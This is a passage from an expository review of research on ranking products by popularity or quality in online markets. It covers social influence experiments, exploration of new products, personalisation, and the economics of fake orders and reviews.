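where sᵢ is product i's share of trials and H is the entropy of those shares, which is largest when people try all products equally often. At r = 0 only diversity counts, and at r = 1 only quality does. No visitor is trying to maximise anything, but the sum explains why r works like a dial between the two goals.

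### Randomising and splitting the visitors

A site may have commercial reasons to accept slightly lower sales in return for less concentration. Researchers at the online marketplace Etsy report in *Revenue, Relevance, Arbitrage and More* (Stanton, Ananthram and colleagues, 2019) that the top few percent of its sellers make most of the sales. If the sellers who dominate popular searches leave, the company loses a lot of revenue at once. New sellers are also worth more to the company over time if they make their first sale quickly.

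Stanton and colleagues point out that mixing new and established sellers within each page of results can still leave the market unequal, because some searches get far more traffic than others. Conversely, if one search lists two established sellers above two new ones and an equally common search does the opposite, both groups get the top places equally often, even though each page looks unbalanced. Stanton and colleagues therefore measure inequality across the whole market and make reducing it one of several goals when they tune the ranking.

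Berbeglia and Van Hentenryck's method aims to prevent one product from taking the whole market. It splits visitors at random into groups, each with its own sales counts. For each group, the site adds random errors to its quality estimates and ranks products by the results. Products of similar quality can therefore rank in a different order in each group. If the top place is visible enough, the product ranked first in a group eventually takes all of that group's sales, so its share of the whole market is the fraction of groups in which it ranked first.

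On its own, splitting visitors into separate groups would reduce concentration under popularity ranking but not under quality ranking, where the same product would win in every group. If the two-product market had many separate groups with fully visible counts, B would win in about 35% of them and A in the rest. The site-wide shares would be almost the same every time, with an HHI of about 0.55 instead of 1. Efficiency would stay at 0.70 on average, compared with 0.80 under quality ranking, and the whole loss would fall on visitors in the groups where B wins.

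The combined method loses far fewer purchases. Berbeglia and Van Hentenryck tested it on a market whose three best songs had qualities of 0.800, 0.795 and 0.790, using random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their formulas give the three songs about 35%, 33% and 31% of the market in the long run. The expected loss of purchases is about 0.6%, calculated by multiplying each weaker song's quality gap by its market share, adding the results and dividing by the best song's quality.

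The random errors hardly help products that are clearly worse. With the same standard deviation, a product of quality 0.5 would rank above one of quality 0.8 in about one group in 60. The loss in quality is largest when the gap between products is somewhat smaller than the standard deviation, because weaker products then still rank first fairly often and the difference in quality is large enough to matter. Sites can set the standard deviation according to how large a difference in quality they are willing to ignore.

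In 50 simulations with 2 million customers each, inequality among the three best songs, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.41, was about 1 under plain quality ranking and about 0.45 under the randomised method. Sales of each song also varied less from run to run under the randomised method. The loss of purchases shrank as more customers arrived and grew slowly with the number of groups, since each group then had fewer visitors to learn from.

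Fewer groups mean less predictable totals. With ten groups, a song that wins each one with probability one third has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points in its overall share. With 100 groups it is 5 points. The market each visitor sees is also as concentrated as before, since one song dominates in every group. The method makes sales fairer to producers, but it does not give visitors a more varied list. It also needs fairly good estimates of quality, like any quality ranking. (Sites may also randomise their lists in order to learn quality, but that is a different purpose.)

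### Groups that develop their own tastes

Separate groups may also favour different kinds of product. In *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, Epstein and colleagues had volunteers record ten physical traits of the AI-generated hybrid animals, such as whether they had eyes, legs or feathers. The researchers then compared the animals that won votes in different worlds.

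Without visible votes, most worlds favoured animals that had a head, eyes and a nose and did not live under water. Several worlds with visible votes instead preferred underwater creatures without eyes or a head. The average distance between worlds, the main measure, was 0.041 without visible votes and 0.073 with them (p = 0.03). With visible votes, the animals that received votes within a single world were also more varied (p = 0.02), even though the votes were more concentrated. Epstein and colleagues conclude that the unpredictability caused by social influence can be useful, because it leads groups to explore unusual options.

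This is a suggestive result from a small experiment. The researchers stopped well short of their planned 1,000 voters because traffic was lower than expected, and they replaced their planned measure of diversity with a simpler one. Of two other measures of the distance between worlds, one gave a borderline result (p = 0.053) and the other showed no effect (p = 0.61), although all three measures showed an effect among the worlds with a list. Participants could add new animals to their own world, and 71% of votes went to these additions. With four worlds per condition, chance differences in what people added may have affected the result.

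The experiment can't measure how much local trends reduce efficiency, because people judged each picture at a glance, with no separate trial that could end without a purchase. Participants who saw votes cast more of their own, about 3.9 each instead of 3.2, so seeing votes at least didn't discourage them.

### When creators respond to the ranking

So far the quality of each product has been fixed. On a video or music platform, creators can put more work into their content if they expect an audience. Zhu and colleagues add this to the model. In each round, visitors try and buy items, the platform updates each item's visibility, and each creator then chooses the quality of their next item to maximise expected income minus production costs.

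Suppose a creator's item gets a share s of all trials and costs pq² to make at quality q. Expected income is proportional to sq, so the creator earns most by choosing

q = s / 2p

A creator with a larger audience makes better work, which attracts more purchases and a still larger audience. This second feedback loop amplifies the first. Purchases depend on s × q, and q grows in proportion to s, so purchases grow with the square of s. With visibility held constant, the next round's trials then grow with s to the power 2r instead of r. The market is therefore sure to have a single outcome only if r is below 0.5, compared with a limit of 1 when quality is fixed.

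The researchers simulated 50 creators with different production costs and r = 0.3, starting from 100 random divisions of attention. They compared constant visibility with visibility that rose slightly with quality, with popularity, or with both. Under each rule, all 100 starts led to the same outcome, so these markets were predictable, but concentration differed between rules. By the formulas for these settings, a creator whose costs are half those of a rival gets 1.7 times as many trials under constant visibility, 2.5 times under quality ranking, 4 times under popularity ranking, and 32 times when the platform uses both quality and popularity.

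Efficiency, measured by purchases per trial, followed the same order. It was highest when ranking used both quality and popularity, followed by popularity alone, quality alone and constant visibility. Popularity ranking beat quality ranking, unlike in the models with fixed quality, because it concentrates attention on creators who can improve their work cheaply and gives them a reason to do so. However, the ranking was very mild, with β = 0.1. At β = 0.25, the exponent 2(r + β) would be 1.1, and early luck could again decide who succeeds.

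The size of these effects depends heavily on the assumed costs. A creator in this model never makes an item whose chance of purchase exceeds its share of trials, so with 50 creators most items are of very low quality compared with those in the earlier examples. The platform also observes quality exactly.

Zhu and colleagues show that the market in this model favours creators who can make mediocre items with little effort over those who need a lot of effort to make anything at all, even if the second group could make excellent work with less effort than the first. They compare this to a barrier to entry, since a creator has to win an audience with modest work before better work is worth the effort.

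## When popularity is a good guide to quality

Shops have good reasons to sort by sales. A sales count takes almost no effort to collect, combines the judgements of many buyers and saves later visitors some searching. In *Bestseller Lists and the Economics of Product Discovery*, Sorensen (2017) notes that over 800 new books and 1,100 new iPhone and iPad apps come out each week on average, far more than anyone could examine.

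Popularity also predicts people's choices fairly well. Cañamares and Castells, in *Exploring social network effects on popularity biases in recommender systems*, describe it as a fairly competitive way to recommend items. Ji, Sun and Zhang found that its predictions on MovieLens, a widely used collection of film ratings, improve by 70% or more when they are based on what was popular at the time each person chose. But a method that predicts choices well may not be good at finding quality. Cañamares and Castells, in *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, point out that the usual tests favour methods that recommend popular items.

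Sales counts are a much better guide to quality when they have not influenced what people try. In the two-product market, if 100 visitors each try A (quality 0.8) or B (quality 0.5) at random, without seeing any sales counts, A outsells B about 97% of the time. If the site instead ranks by sales and shows the counts from the start, B ends up permanently ahead in about 35% of markets.

### Some choices by quality, others by rank

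Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, asked how much influence popularity can have before it does harm. They simulated a market of 1,000 items with qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − β, a visitor ignores popularity and picks an item with a chance proportional to its quality. With probability β, the visitor ignores quality and goes by popularity rank, and the chance of picking the item in place r is proportional to

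r^(−α)

The exponent α sets how strongly these visitors favour the top of the list. At α = 0 they pick at random. The top item gets 13% of their choices at α = 1, 61% at α = 2 and 83% at α = 3.

The average quality of the chosen items is 2/3 when nobody follows popularity (β = 0) and 1/2 when everybody does (β = 1), because quality then has no influence. Between these extremes, the effect of popularity depends on α. Near α = 1, average quality was highest when about 30% of choices followed popularity. For α below 1, any popularity-based choice lowered average quality, and at α = 3 popularity also tended to lower it. In an earlier version of the paper, Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) found that the best share was about 40%, using runs of a million choices instead of 100 million.

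A calculation from the model helps to explain the peak. When β is 0.3 and the order has settled, the top item gets so many choices from its rank alone that no second-place item, however good, can overtake it. Roughly the first five places are secure in this way, both at α = 1 and at α = 2. At α = 1, these places get 31% of the choices that follow popularity, so most such choices go to items further down, where better items can still rise. At α = 2, they get 89%, so average quality depends on which items reached the top early. In the simulations, average quality kept rising at α = 1, but at α = 2 it stopped improving early and differed more between runs.

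Concentration also increases with α. At β = 0.3, the top item gets about 4% of all choices at α = 1 and about 18% at α = 2.

Ciampaglia and colleagues also measured how well the order by popularity matched the order by quality, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The match is perfect at β = 0 and gets worse as β rises, slowly at first and abruptly near β = 1. Near α = 1, a site can therefore raise the average quality of what people choose while making its list slightly less accurate. When α is large, the list can be nearly accurate while average quality is low, because most items are chosen only for their quality but a few poor items at the top take many of the choices.

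Ciampaglia and colleagues suggest that a site could estimate α from how often people use each place in its list and then adjust β. The best value of β probably won't carry over directly, since it depends on how well people judge quality. In this model they judge it rather poorly, because they are only twice as likely to choose an item of quality 1 as one of quality 0.5. The model is also harsher than the trial-offer model in that a visitor who follows popularity always takes the item, whereas a visitor in a trial-offer market can try a popular product and then decline it.

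*Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a simulation in which quality had a weight of only 0.10 in users' choices, while social influence and platform feedback had weights of 0.45 each. Channels of different quality often became about equally popular, and lower-quality channels sometimes became very popular after an early advantage.

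### Comparing several items before choosing

People often look at a few products and take the one they like best. Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues modelled this behaviour in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (2022). In their model, each visitor inspects K items and picks the best. Popular items are more likely to be among the K, again in proportion to r^(−α). The researchers asked how large K must be for the popularity ranking to end up matching the quality ranking, whatever happened early on.

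One example is a video service that offers 100 films of the same genre. If α = 0, popularity doesn't influence which films people inspect. The best film then collects the most choices in the long run even if each visitor inspects only two films, because it wins every comparison it is in. But it gets only 2% of all choices because few visitors come across it, and many people choose mediocre films.

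A mild preference for popular films makes matters worse. Suppose α is 0.5, visitors still inspect two films, and the second-best film is the most popular, followed by the best film. The 0.4% of visitors who inspect both pick the best film. Another 7.1% inspect the best film and a weaker one, while 10.1% inspect the second-best film and a weaker one. The second-best film therefore gets more choices and keeps its lead. Gaeta and colleagues found that visitors would have to inspect at least nine films to rule this out. When α is above 0 and no greater than 1, the number needed grows without limit as the list gets longer.

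If α is above 1, a small K is enough for a list of any length. People then inspect mostly popular films, so they often see the two leading films together and can correct their order. The drawback is concentration, as shown by the following figures, calculated from the model for 100 films.

| α | Films inspected | Can a worse film stay on top? | Best film's share when it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | No | 2% |
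| 0.5 | 2 | Yes | 11% |
| 0.5 | 9 | No | About 40% |
| 2 | 3 | No | 96% |

The last case is as predictable as the first, but it comes close to the monopoly that quality ranking produces in the trial-offer model.

When K is too small, wrong orders are common. In simulations where all items started level, they appeared about as often as the right one. But the mistakes are mostly near the top. With ten items, α = 1 and K = 2, for example, four different orders can last, and they differ only in the first three places.

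Visitors who just take the bestseller do much more damage. If α = 0 and everyone else inspects two of the 100 films, the second-best film can stay on top once it gets there if only about 0.02% of visitors take the bestseller. If everyone else inspects nine films, it takes about 0.7%. Once half of all visitors take the bestseller, the others can't guarantee the right order however carefully they choose, because the leading film gets at least half of all choices.

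These results assume that visitors agree about which film is best and always recognise it among those they inspect. They also describe the long run, and Gaeta and colleagues found that a stronger preference for popular items generally made the order take longer to settle.

### Buyers who reason about what sales mean

*Observational Learning and Demand for Search Goods* (Hendricks, Sorensen and Wiseman, 2012) models buyers who weigh the evidence from sales against the cost of inspecting a product themselves. The product is either good or bad, and more people like a good one. Each visitor sees how many earlier visitors bought the product and has a private hint about it, such as a song title that sounds appealing. The visitor then decides whether to spend time or money inspecting the product, and buys it only if they inspect it and like it. Nobody can see how many people inspected the product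 without buying it, so low sales may mean that few people liked it or that few people inspected it.

A bad product always ends up ignored in this model. If people kept inspecting it, its low sales would eventually reveal that it was bad, and they would stop. Buyers may also give up on a good product after a run of poor early sales. Nobody then inspects it, so no new purchases can correct the mistake. Hendricks and colleagues call this a bad herd and show that, under certain conditions on the private hints, its probability is

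l₀ / l̄

Here l₀ is the initial odds that the product is bad, and l̄ is the odds at which even the visitor with the most encouraging hint stops inspecting.

For example, suppose 40% of people like a good product and 10% like a bad one, and those who like it gain 10 on average. If inspecting costs 2.50, it is worthwhile only for someone with at least a 25% chance of liking the product. If the most encouraging hint doubles a person's odds of liking it, everyone stops inspecting once the odds that it is bad reach 6 to 1. A good product that starts at even odds therefore has a 1 in 6 chance of ending up ignored. If inspecting costs 3, people stop at odds of about 2.9 to 1, and the chance rises to 34%.

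Hendricks and colleagues tested the model on data from MusicLab's sorted-column experiment, using the last 200 visitors to each social-influence world. They measured quality by downloads per play among people who saw no download counts. In five of the eight worlds, between 18% and 30% of these last visitors played the best song, but in two others only 2.5% and 3.5% did. The estimated probability that visitors would end up ignoring a song ranged from 50% for the best song to 96% for the worst.

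After playing a song, visitors were no more likely to download it if it was popular. If anything, they were slightly less likely to, probably because popular songs drew listeners who didn't find the titles especially appealing. This suggests that people used the download counts to decide which songs to try, and not because they wanted to own what others owned.

However, the column in this test put popular songs at the top, so position alone could have produced some of the neglect. When Hendricks and colleagues repeated the analysis on the grid, where position was random, the estimates pointed in the same direction but were too imprecise to confirm the result. Van de Rijt also found that better songs were still recovering in the sorted column, which suggests that some neglected songs might have caught up with more than 700 visitors.

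Lu and Yu (2026), in *The Economics of Bestsellers*, compare a shop that shows sales ranks with one that shows sales volumes and one that shows neither. The shop sells two products, each of high or low value. Early customers see no sales information and inspect one of the products at random. If it disappoints, those with low search costs also inspect the other, while the rest buy the one they inspected. Later customers see the sales information the shop displays, if any.

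Suppose each of two products has a 60% chance of being good, and one of three early buyers is willing to inspect both. If only one product is good, the bad one outsells it only if the other two buyers both happen to pick the bad one, which has a 25% chance. Overall, the bestseller has a 72% chance of being good and the other product 48%. Later customers learn more if they can also see sales volumes. The bestseller has an 84% chance of being good if it leads by three sales to none and 68% if it leads by two to one.

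Lu and Yu prove that later customers are on average better off with ranks than with no information, and better off still with volumes, though they do not always buy better products. Suppose a good product is worth 6, a bad one is worth 2, and inspecting a product costs the customer 2. Without sales information, the customer inspects the second product if the first is bad, and ends up with a good one 84% of the time. With ranks, the customer starts with the bestseller. If it is bad, the other product has only a 43% chance of being good, so inspecting it isn't worth the cost. The customer gets a good product only 72% of the time, but the average gain after search costs rises from 2.56 to 2.88.

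Shops and customers may therefore prefer different displays. Showing ranks never lowers expected sales in this model, but showing sales volumes can. If good products are rare, nearly equal sales suggest that both products are bad, and some customers leave without looking at either. A shop maximising sales may do better with ranks when it has many early customers or sells high-value products. These results assume that sales are genuine, but sellers on real platforms sometimes place fake orders.

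### How much the counts depend on inspection

In Lu and Yu's model, being the bestseller is evidence of quality only because some early buyers compare the products. If no early buyers were willing to inspect both, the bestseller's chance of being good would stay at 60%. If a third of them are willing, a bad product outsells a good one 25% of the time after three purchases, 11% after nine and 1.5% after 27. Sales counts become reliable quickly because these buyers choose independently.

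Once visitors can see the purchase counts, more purchases don't necessarily make popularity a better guide to quality. In the model by Ciampaglia and colleagues, choices that follow popularity add no information about quality to the counts. In the trial-offer model, each visitor tries only one product, so a purchase never comes from comparing products.

In the ten-song experiment by Antenore and colleagues, by contrast, the students had time to hear every song, so the download counts did little harm but also gave them little useful information.

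Popularity is also better at ruling out poor products than at picking the best one, as the MusicLab results suggested. In the model by Gaeta and colleagues, errors occur mostly among the best items, and in the model by Hendricks and colleagues, buyers eventually stop inspecting bad products. But Hendricks and colleagues note that if people could buy without inspecting products first, everyone could end up buying a bad one.

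Displaying popularity can lead customers to inspect products less. In the example from Lu and Yu's model, the customer who would otherwise have compared both products buys the bestseller whether it is good or bad. If the shop counts that purchase, the bestseller's lead grows but provides no more information about its quality.

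## Estimating quality on a working platform

The theorems about quality ranking take the products' relative quality as given. A working site has to estimate quality from its own records, which depend on how it has ranked the products so far. Pooling readers from 16 worlds eased this problem in the science-story experiment, but a shop has only one market to learn from.

### Three purchases from five trials

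Suppose a new product has 3 purchases from 5 trials and an established one has 300 from 600. Their estimated qualities are 0.60 and 0.50, so a simple quality ranking puts the new product first. But five trials are weak evidence. A product with a true quality of 0.5 gets at least three purchases from five trials half the time, and one with a quality of 0.3 does so 16% of the time. If a site adds 100 products of quality 0.3 and gives each five trials, about 16 will rank above the established product.

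Even the established product's standard error of 0.02 is too large to distinguish products of similar quality. A site needs nearly 5,000 trials of each product to tell a quality of 0.62 from one of 0.60 with reasonable confidence, and many more if it estimates quality separately for different groups of customers.

One remedy is to combine a product's record with a prior estimate, which is the quality the site would expect before it had any data. Maglaras, Scarsini and colleagues, in *Social Learning from Online Reviews with Product Choice*, use this method to describe how buyers learn from reviews. Quality in their model is the probability that a buyer likes the product, but the formula works equally well for purchases per trial. If a product has L purchases from B trials, its estimated quality is

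(L + L₀) / (B + B₀)

where L₀/B₀ is the prior estimate and B₀ is the number of trials it counts for. Suppose a typical product has a quality of 0.4 and the site gives this prior the weight of 20 trials, so that L₀ is 8 and B₀ is 20. The new product's estimate is then 11/25 = 0.44 and the established one's is 308/620 = 0.497, which puts the established product first.

A site can also give each product its own prior. In *Treating cold start in product search by priors*, Gupta, Dreossi and colleagues (2020) at Amazon predicted how customers would respond to new products and used the predictions in the search ranking. In a test on 140 million searches, this made new products appear more often and increased customer engagement. Han, Castells and colleagues, also at Amazon, warn in *Addressing Cold Start in Product Search via Empirical Bayes* that showing new products can reduce revenue.

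### The people who try a product

A product's place in the list also affects who tries it, and so its measured conversion rate. Suppose jazz fans buy a certain album 80% of the time after trying it and other people do so 20% of the time. When the album is far down the list, nine in ten people who try it are fans, so its measured quality is 0.74. If the site moves it to the top, more people try it out of curiosity, only three in ten are fans, and its measured quality drops to 0.38. If half of the people who try a rival album buy it, and the site uses only recent data, the two albums could keep swapping places.

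Jin and Sun (2025), in *Entry and Advertising on Digital Platforms*, found signs of such differences among shoppers on a large Chinese e-commerce platform. Those who clicked on new sellers' products tended to look at more sellers per search than other shoppers, so the two groups' purchase rates are not directly comparable.

A site can avoid this distortion by showing products in random order to randomly chosen visitors, as the MusicLab researchers did in their independent condition. But those visitors get a worse list than the site could have given them.

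### When a good product stays at the bottom

A site collects hardly any data on a product that hardly anyone sees, so if it has underestimated the product's quality, it may take a very long time to find out. Exploration means showing little-known products to learn how good they are. Maglaras and colleagues studied what a site loses by not exploring.

In the model, visitors read earlier buyers' reviews and have to make more effort to reach products further down the list. If each step down the list takes the same extra effort, sales at each position are a fixed fraction of sales at the position above. Visitors effectively choose among the first 15 to 20 products when that fraction is 0.82, and among the first four to six when it is 0.45.

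The simplest policy, which Maglaras and colleagues call greedy, always ranks products by their current estimated quality. This is the best order for the next visitor when all prices are equal. In this model, a greedy site eventually finds the right order because even the last product on the list sells occasionally, but it can take far too long.

The worst case is a list where the best product starts with the lowest possible estimate and everyone already knows how good the others are. Suppose there are 20 products, and each sells about 0.61 times as much as the one ranked above it. The best product has a quality of 1, but buyers initially estimate it at 0, and that estimate carries the weight of 100 reviews. The other 19 have a known quality of 0.8. The best product needs 400 purchases before its estimate reaches 400/500 = 0.8 and it can move up. From last place, it sells less than one unit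 for every 13,000 that the top product sells, so the top product will have sold more than five million units by then.

Maglaras and colleagues measure each policy by its regret, which is the revenue it loses compared with a platform that knows every product's quality from the start. Greedy ranking's worst-case regret grows exponentially with the number of products if each step down the list takes the same extra effort, but at most linearly if the extra effort shrinks quickly enough with each step. A shorter list therefore greatly reduces greedy ranking's worst-case regret.

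Their alternative, the semi-greedy policy, adds a credit for little-bought products to the estimated quality:

u / (B + B₀)

Here u sets how much the site explores. The credit is largest for a product without any purchases and shrinks as purchases accumulate. With u = 2, the new product's score in the earlier example rises from 0.44 to 0.52 and the established product's from 0.497 to 0.500, so the new product gets the higher place. If only three of its next ten trials lead to purchases, its score falls to 0.46 and it returns to the lower place.

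In the 20-product example, a credit with u = 60 would cut the number of purchases the best product needs from 400 to 100, once the other products have sold enough for their own credits to fade. It would also reduce the worst-case regret to about a third, according to the formula Maglaras and colleagues derived for long lists. Even with the credit, the regret grows exponentially with the length of the list.

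They also simulated 100,000 random markets for each of four settings and included a third policy, which gives every product a turn at the top until it has a minimum number of sales. The table shows the median regret, which is roughly the number of lost sales because each product costs 1.

| Effort of moving down the list | Products | Greedy | Semi-greedy | A turn at the top for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
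| Same for every step | 10 | 98 | 55 | 150 |
| Same for every step | 50 | 3.9 million | 2,200 | 6,200 |
| Less for each further step | 10 | 22 | 18 | 59 |
| Less for each further step | 50 | 136 | 132 | 313 |

Exploration matters a great deal when the list is long and people rarely reach the end, but very little when they scroll easily. Giving every product a turn at the top wastes sales on clearly poor products. However, this policy lost less than the semi-greedy policy in the most extreme of the markets with 50 products and constant effort.

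The model follows average purchases, so a good product never gets a run of bad reviews by chance. The greedy policy's losses come entirely from wrong initial estimates. On a real site, a chance run of bad reviews could also lower a good product's ranking, so the greedy policy may do worse there than it does in the model.

### How many newcomers to show at once

The first page of search results has room for only a few products, so each new product shown there displaces an established one. Baek, Dinev and Lykouris (2026), in *Optimal Exploration of New Products under Assortment Decisions*, asked which products a platform should show while it learns about a new one. In their model, the platform finds out how attractive a new product is as soon as one customer buys and reviews it. They proved that it is always better to show the new product with the strongest established ones, even though showing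 it alone would bring that first purchase soonest.

A short calculation shows why. Let w be the newcomer's attractiveness before anyone has reviewed it, W the total attractiveness of the products shown with it, and 1 the attractiveness of buying nothing. A visitor buys the newcomer with probability w/(1 + W + w), so the first purchase takes (1 + W + w)/w visitors on average. Suppose the platform could sell to a proportion R of visitors if it knew everything. Each visitor during the wait then costs it R − (W + w)/(1 + W + w) sales, and the total cost is

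(R − (1 − R)(W + w)) / w

This falls as W rises, so stronger companions always reduce the cost, even though they make the wait longer.

For example, suppose a page has three places and each established product has an attractiveness of 1. The newcomer's attractiveness is 0.5 until someone reviews it, with a 60% chance that it turns out to be 3. R is then 0.8. If the platform shows the newcomer alone, it waits an average of three visitors for a review and loses 1.4 sales. If it also shows two established products, it waits an average of seven visitors but loses 0.6 sales.

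When there are several newcomers, the best number to show at once rises with their chance of beating the established products, but doesn't depend on how likely people are to buy them before any reviews exist. Baek and colleagues also showed that two standard learning methods can lose far more than the best policy. Upper confidence bound, which ranks products by an optimistic estimate of their quality, shows too many newcomers, and Thompson sampling, which ranks them by a random draw from their plausible qualities, shows too few. The semi-greedy credit is also a form of optimism about little-known products, so a site that adds many products at once may need to limit how many it shows together.

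Baek and colleagues assume that a single purchase reveals a product's quality exactly, but in the earlier example even five trials reveal little. They relax this assumption only for a single newcomer. They also assume that the platform sells the same products forever, so exploration is always worthwhile in the end. A shop selling this winter's coats has much less time to benefit from what it learns.

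Some platforms already explore. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) describes an app store that gives newcomers a high initial quality score in its advertising auctions. Of the newcomers that started bidding in the first week of the data, 80% appeared on users' screens at least 100 times within six months. Even 100 appearances can provide very little data, since they would produce only five trials if one viewer in 20 clicked.

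*Cold Start to Improve Market Thickness on Online Advertising Platforms* reports a randomised experiment on a large video-sharing platform. An algorithm that explored new advertisements raised their rate of successful starts by 62%. It cost the platform 0.7% of its short-term revenue but increased long-term advertising revenue by at least 5%.

Too little exploration may also lower the quality of new work. In the theoretical model of *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025), creators who expect little early exposure put in less effort. The platform then rates new creators as poor and tests them even less.

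### Using advertising to choose new products

A platform could learn about new products more easily if it had other evidence of their quality. Sellers usually know more about their products than the platform does, and those with good products may be more willing to advertise them. Yang, Sahni and colleagues (2024), in *Advertising as Information for Ranking E-Commerce Search Listings*, tested this idea at JD.com, a large Chinese e-commerce company.

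An experiment randomly assigned about 3.84 million users to each of two versions of the search ranking. Both versions moved new products up the results. Version B also took into account how likely sellers were to advertise each new product, so its users saw more of the advertised ones.

Users of version B placed 0.58% more orders than users of version A (p = 0.002). The total value of their purchases was 0.27% higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.55), because a few very large purchases make the average noisy. When Yang and colleagues left out the 10% of users who spent most and the 10% who spent least, the difference in purchase value rose to 0.75% (p = 0.02).

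The gains came from people who had used the search engine in the 30 days before the experiment. They made up more than half of the users. In version B, the proportion who bought something was 0.30% higher in relative terms, and their purchases were worth 0.73% more. There was no significant difference among the other users.

Both versions promoted new products, so the experiment measured the value of the advertising data, not of exploration. Gains of less than 1% are small for any one customer but worthwhile for a company this large that already has the data.

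Yang and colleagues then compared product categories where JD.com had introduced the new ranking with those where it had not. They estimate that the new ranking raised orders for new products by about 48% and the value of those orders by about 77%, with no detectable change in sales of older products. These estimates have wide margins of error, and the comparison was not randomised.

If sellers learned that advertising also improved their place in the ordinary results, sellers of poor products would have a reason to advertise too, and advertising might become a worse guide to quality. Yang and colleagues found no significant rise in clicks on advertisements in the affected categories, and new products' ratings did not get worse. But sellers may need more time to understand the rule and respond to it.

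### How few new sellers succeed

Advertising can help a platform identify good newcomers only if newcomers advertise. On the platform that Jin and Sun studied, only 7% of new sellers advertised in their first year. The table shows how many new sellers reached each stage, per 10,000 who had registered and passed an identity check. Jin and Sun count a seller as successful if its monthly revenue is in the top 10% of all sellers.

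| Per 10,000 registered sellers | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Had any visitors in the first year | 3,246 | 5,069 |
| Averaged over 100 visitors a month | 2,791 | 2,280 |
| Earned any revenue | 1,940 | 1,525 |
| Successful in the first month | 87 | 62 |
| Successful after twelve months | 59 | 43 |

In 2019, the platform sent visitors to a larger proportion of new sellers than in 2015, but a smaller proportion got more than 100 visitors a month. Fewer than 1% of new sellers succeeded in either year. Spreading visitors more thinly gives more sellers a chance but makes the estimates of their quality less reliable.

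Low success rates alone do not show that the platform explored too little, because most new sellers might have been low quality. Jin and Sun therefore looked at about 6 million searches from May to August 2019 in which a shopper had clicked on at least three products. When a shopper clicked on products from both new and established sellers, the new sellers' products were 1.3 percentage points more likely to sell than the established sellers' products, which sold 17% of the time on average. Buyers also returned new sellers' products slightly less often and were slightly more likely to buy from the same seller again.

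If the platform had been exploring heavily, new sellers should have done worse on average than established ones, because many of the unknown products it showed would have been poor. Jin and Sun conclude that the platform showed new sellers too rarely. But the new sellers that shoppers clicked on may have been the best ones, and the next ones shown could be weaker.

A second comparison partly addresses this concern. Jin and Sun compared searches for the same words on the same day, with the same number of clicks, and controlled for differences between shoppers. Each additional new seller among the clicked products was associated with a 0.3 percentage point higher chance of a purchase, from a base of 4.1%. That is an increase of about 7%, although they give it as 3% in their text. The increase fell to 0.2 points when they controlled for differences between sellers, such as price and rating.

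This result is weaker evidence than a randomised test of extra exposure would be, because the clicks weren't assigned at random and the researchers couldn't see how the platform had ranked the products. For example, a shopper who is ready to buy may search more adventurously.

In one experiment, Jin and Sun offered free online training to a random subset of new sellers. The training increased advertising by 2.3% and visitors by 1.3%. New sellers' advantage over established ones shrank slightly, as expected if more of them were reaching customers, but the change was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The increase in advertising was probably too small to affect the whole market much.

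### Fake orders and fake reviews

Sellers also have a reason to distort the data that a ranking uses, since fake orders make a product look more popular. According to an Alibaba vice-president, about 1.2 million merchants on the company's Taobao marketplace, or 17% of the total, faked 500 million transactions in 2013.

Jin, Yang and Hosanagar (2023) quote that estimate in *To Brush or Not to Brush*. They model two sellers, one with a more popular product than the other, who can pay for fake orders to improve their ranking. If neither cheats, using sales in the ranking helps customers, because sales show which product people prefer. Both sellers cheat if it is cheap, and the effects cancel out, but neither does if it is expensive enough.

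Between these extremes, making cheating more expensive can backfire. The more popular seller cheats mainly to protect its lead, while the less popular one cheats to have any chance at first place. As the cost rises, the more popular seller cheats less, and the other cheats more because it faces less competition. Customers can then be worse off than if the ranking had ignored sales.

Fake reviews can distort estimates of quality. In *Hijacking online reviews*, Fujisaki and Yang (2026) simulated 50 items rated by honest users, who preferred to try items with high average ratings, and by one dishonest reviewer, who rated only two items. The dishonest reviewer noticeably distorted the ratings when items started with no honest reviews, but added almost no error when each item started with five to ten. Raising a poor item's rating was easier than lowering a good one's. The distortion also shrank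 when some users deliberately tried low-rated items, and most of that benefit came from the first 10% of such users.

Fake purchases affect the two kinds of ranking differently. In the earlier example, ten fake purchases would raise the new product from 3 sales to 13, still far below the established product's 300. Under popularity ranking, fake purchases therefore matter most between products with similar sales, such as two that have just launched. Under a simple quality ranking, the same ten purchases would raise the new product's estimate from 3/5 to 13/15, or 0.87, well above the established product's 0.50. Ten fake purchases of the established product would change its estimate by less than 0.01. Quality ranking is therefore better protected for products with a long record but more exposed for those with few trials, which exploration is meant to help.

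A stronger prior reduces the risk from fake purchases but slows down honest newcomers. If the prior estimate of 0.4 counts for 100 trials instead of 20, the new product's score after ten fake purchases is 0.46, still below the established product's 0.49. But a newcomer with a true quality of 0.8 would need about 28 trials to overtake the established product, compared with seven under the weaker prior.

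Platforms can also look for fake orders and penalise the sellers, though *To Brush or Not to Brush* cites evidence that they catch and seriously punish only a small proportion. In the paper's model, the best ranking gives sales a moderate weight alongside data that fake orders cannot change, unless cheating has a middling cost, when ranking purely by sales works better. Counting only recent sales shortens the time each fake order is useful, but in some cases it leads the weaker seller to cheat more.

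Fujisaki and Yang recommend holding back popularity information until an item has enough honest reviews, varying which new items people see early on, and watching for isolated suspicious ratings as well as large campaigns. Their simulation has only one dishonest reviewer, so the five to ten honest reviews that gave protection there may not be enough against an organised group.

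## Different tastes and personalised recommendation

A quality ranking serves some visitors badly when tastes differ, as in the earlier example where 60% would buy only A and 40% only B. If the site could tell the two groups apart and show each its favourite, every trial would end in a purchase. A would have 60% of sales and B 40% in every parallel world, so the market would be predictable. Its HHI would be 0.52, compared with 1 if everyone tried only A.

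Personalised recommenders aim at this outcome, but they have to infer each person's taste from past behaviour, which also depends on what was popular.

### A class with fewer items can get more clicks

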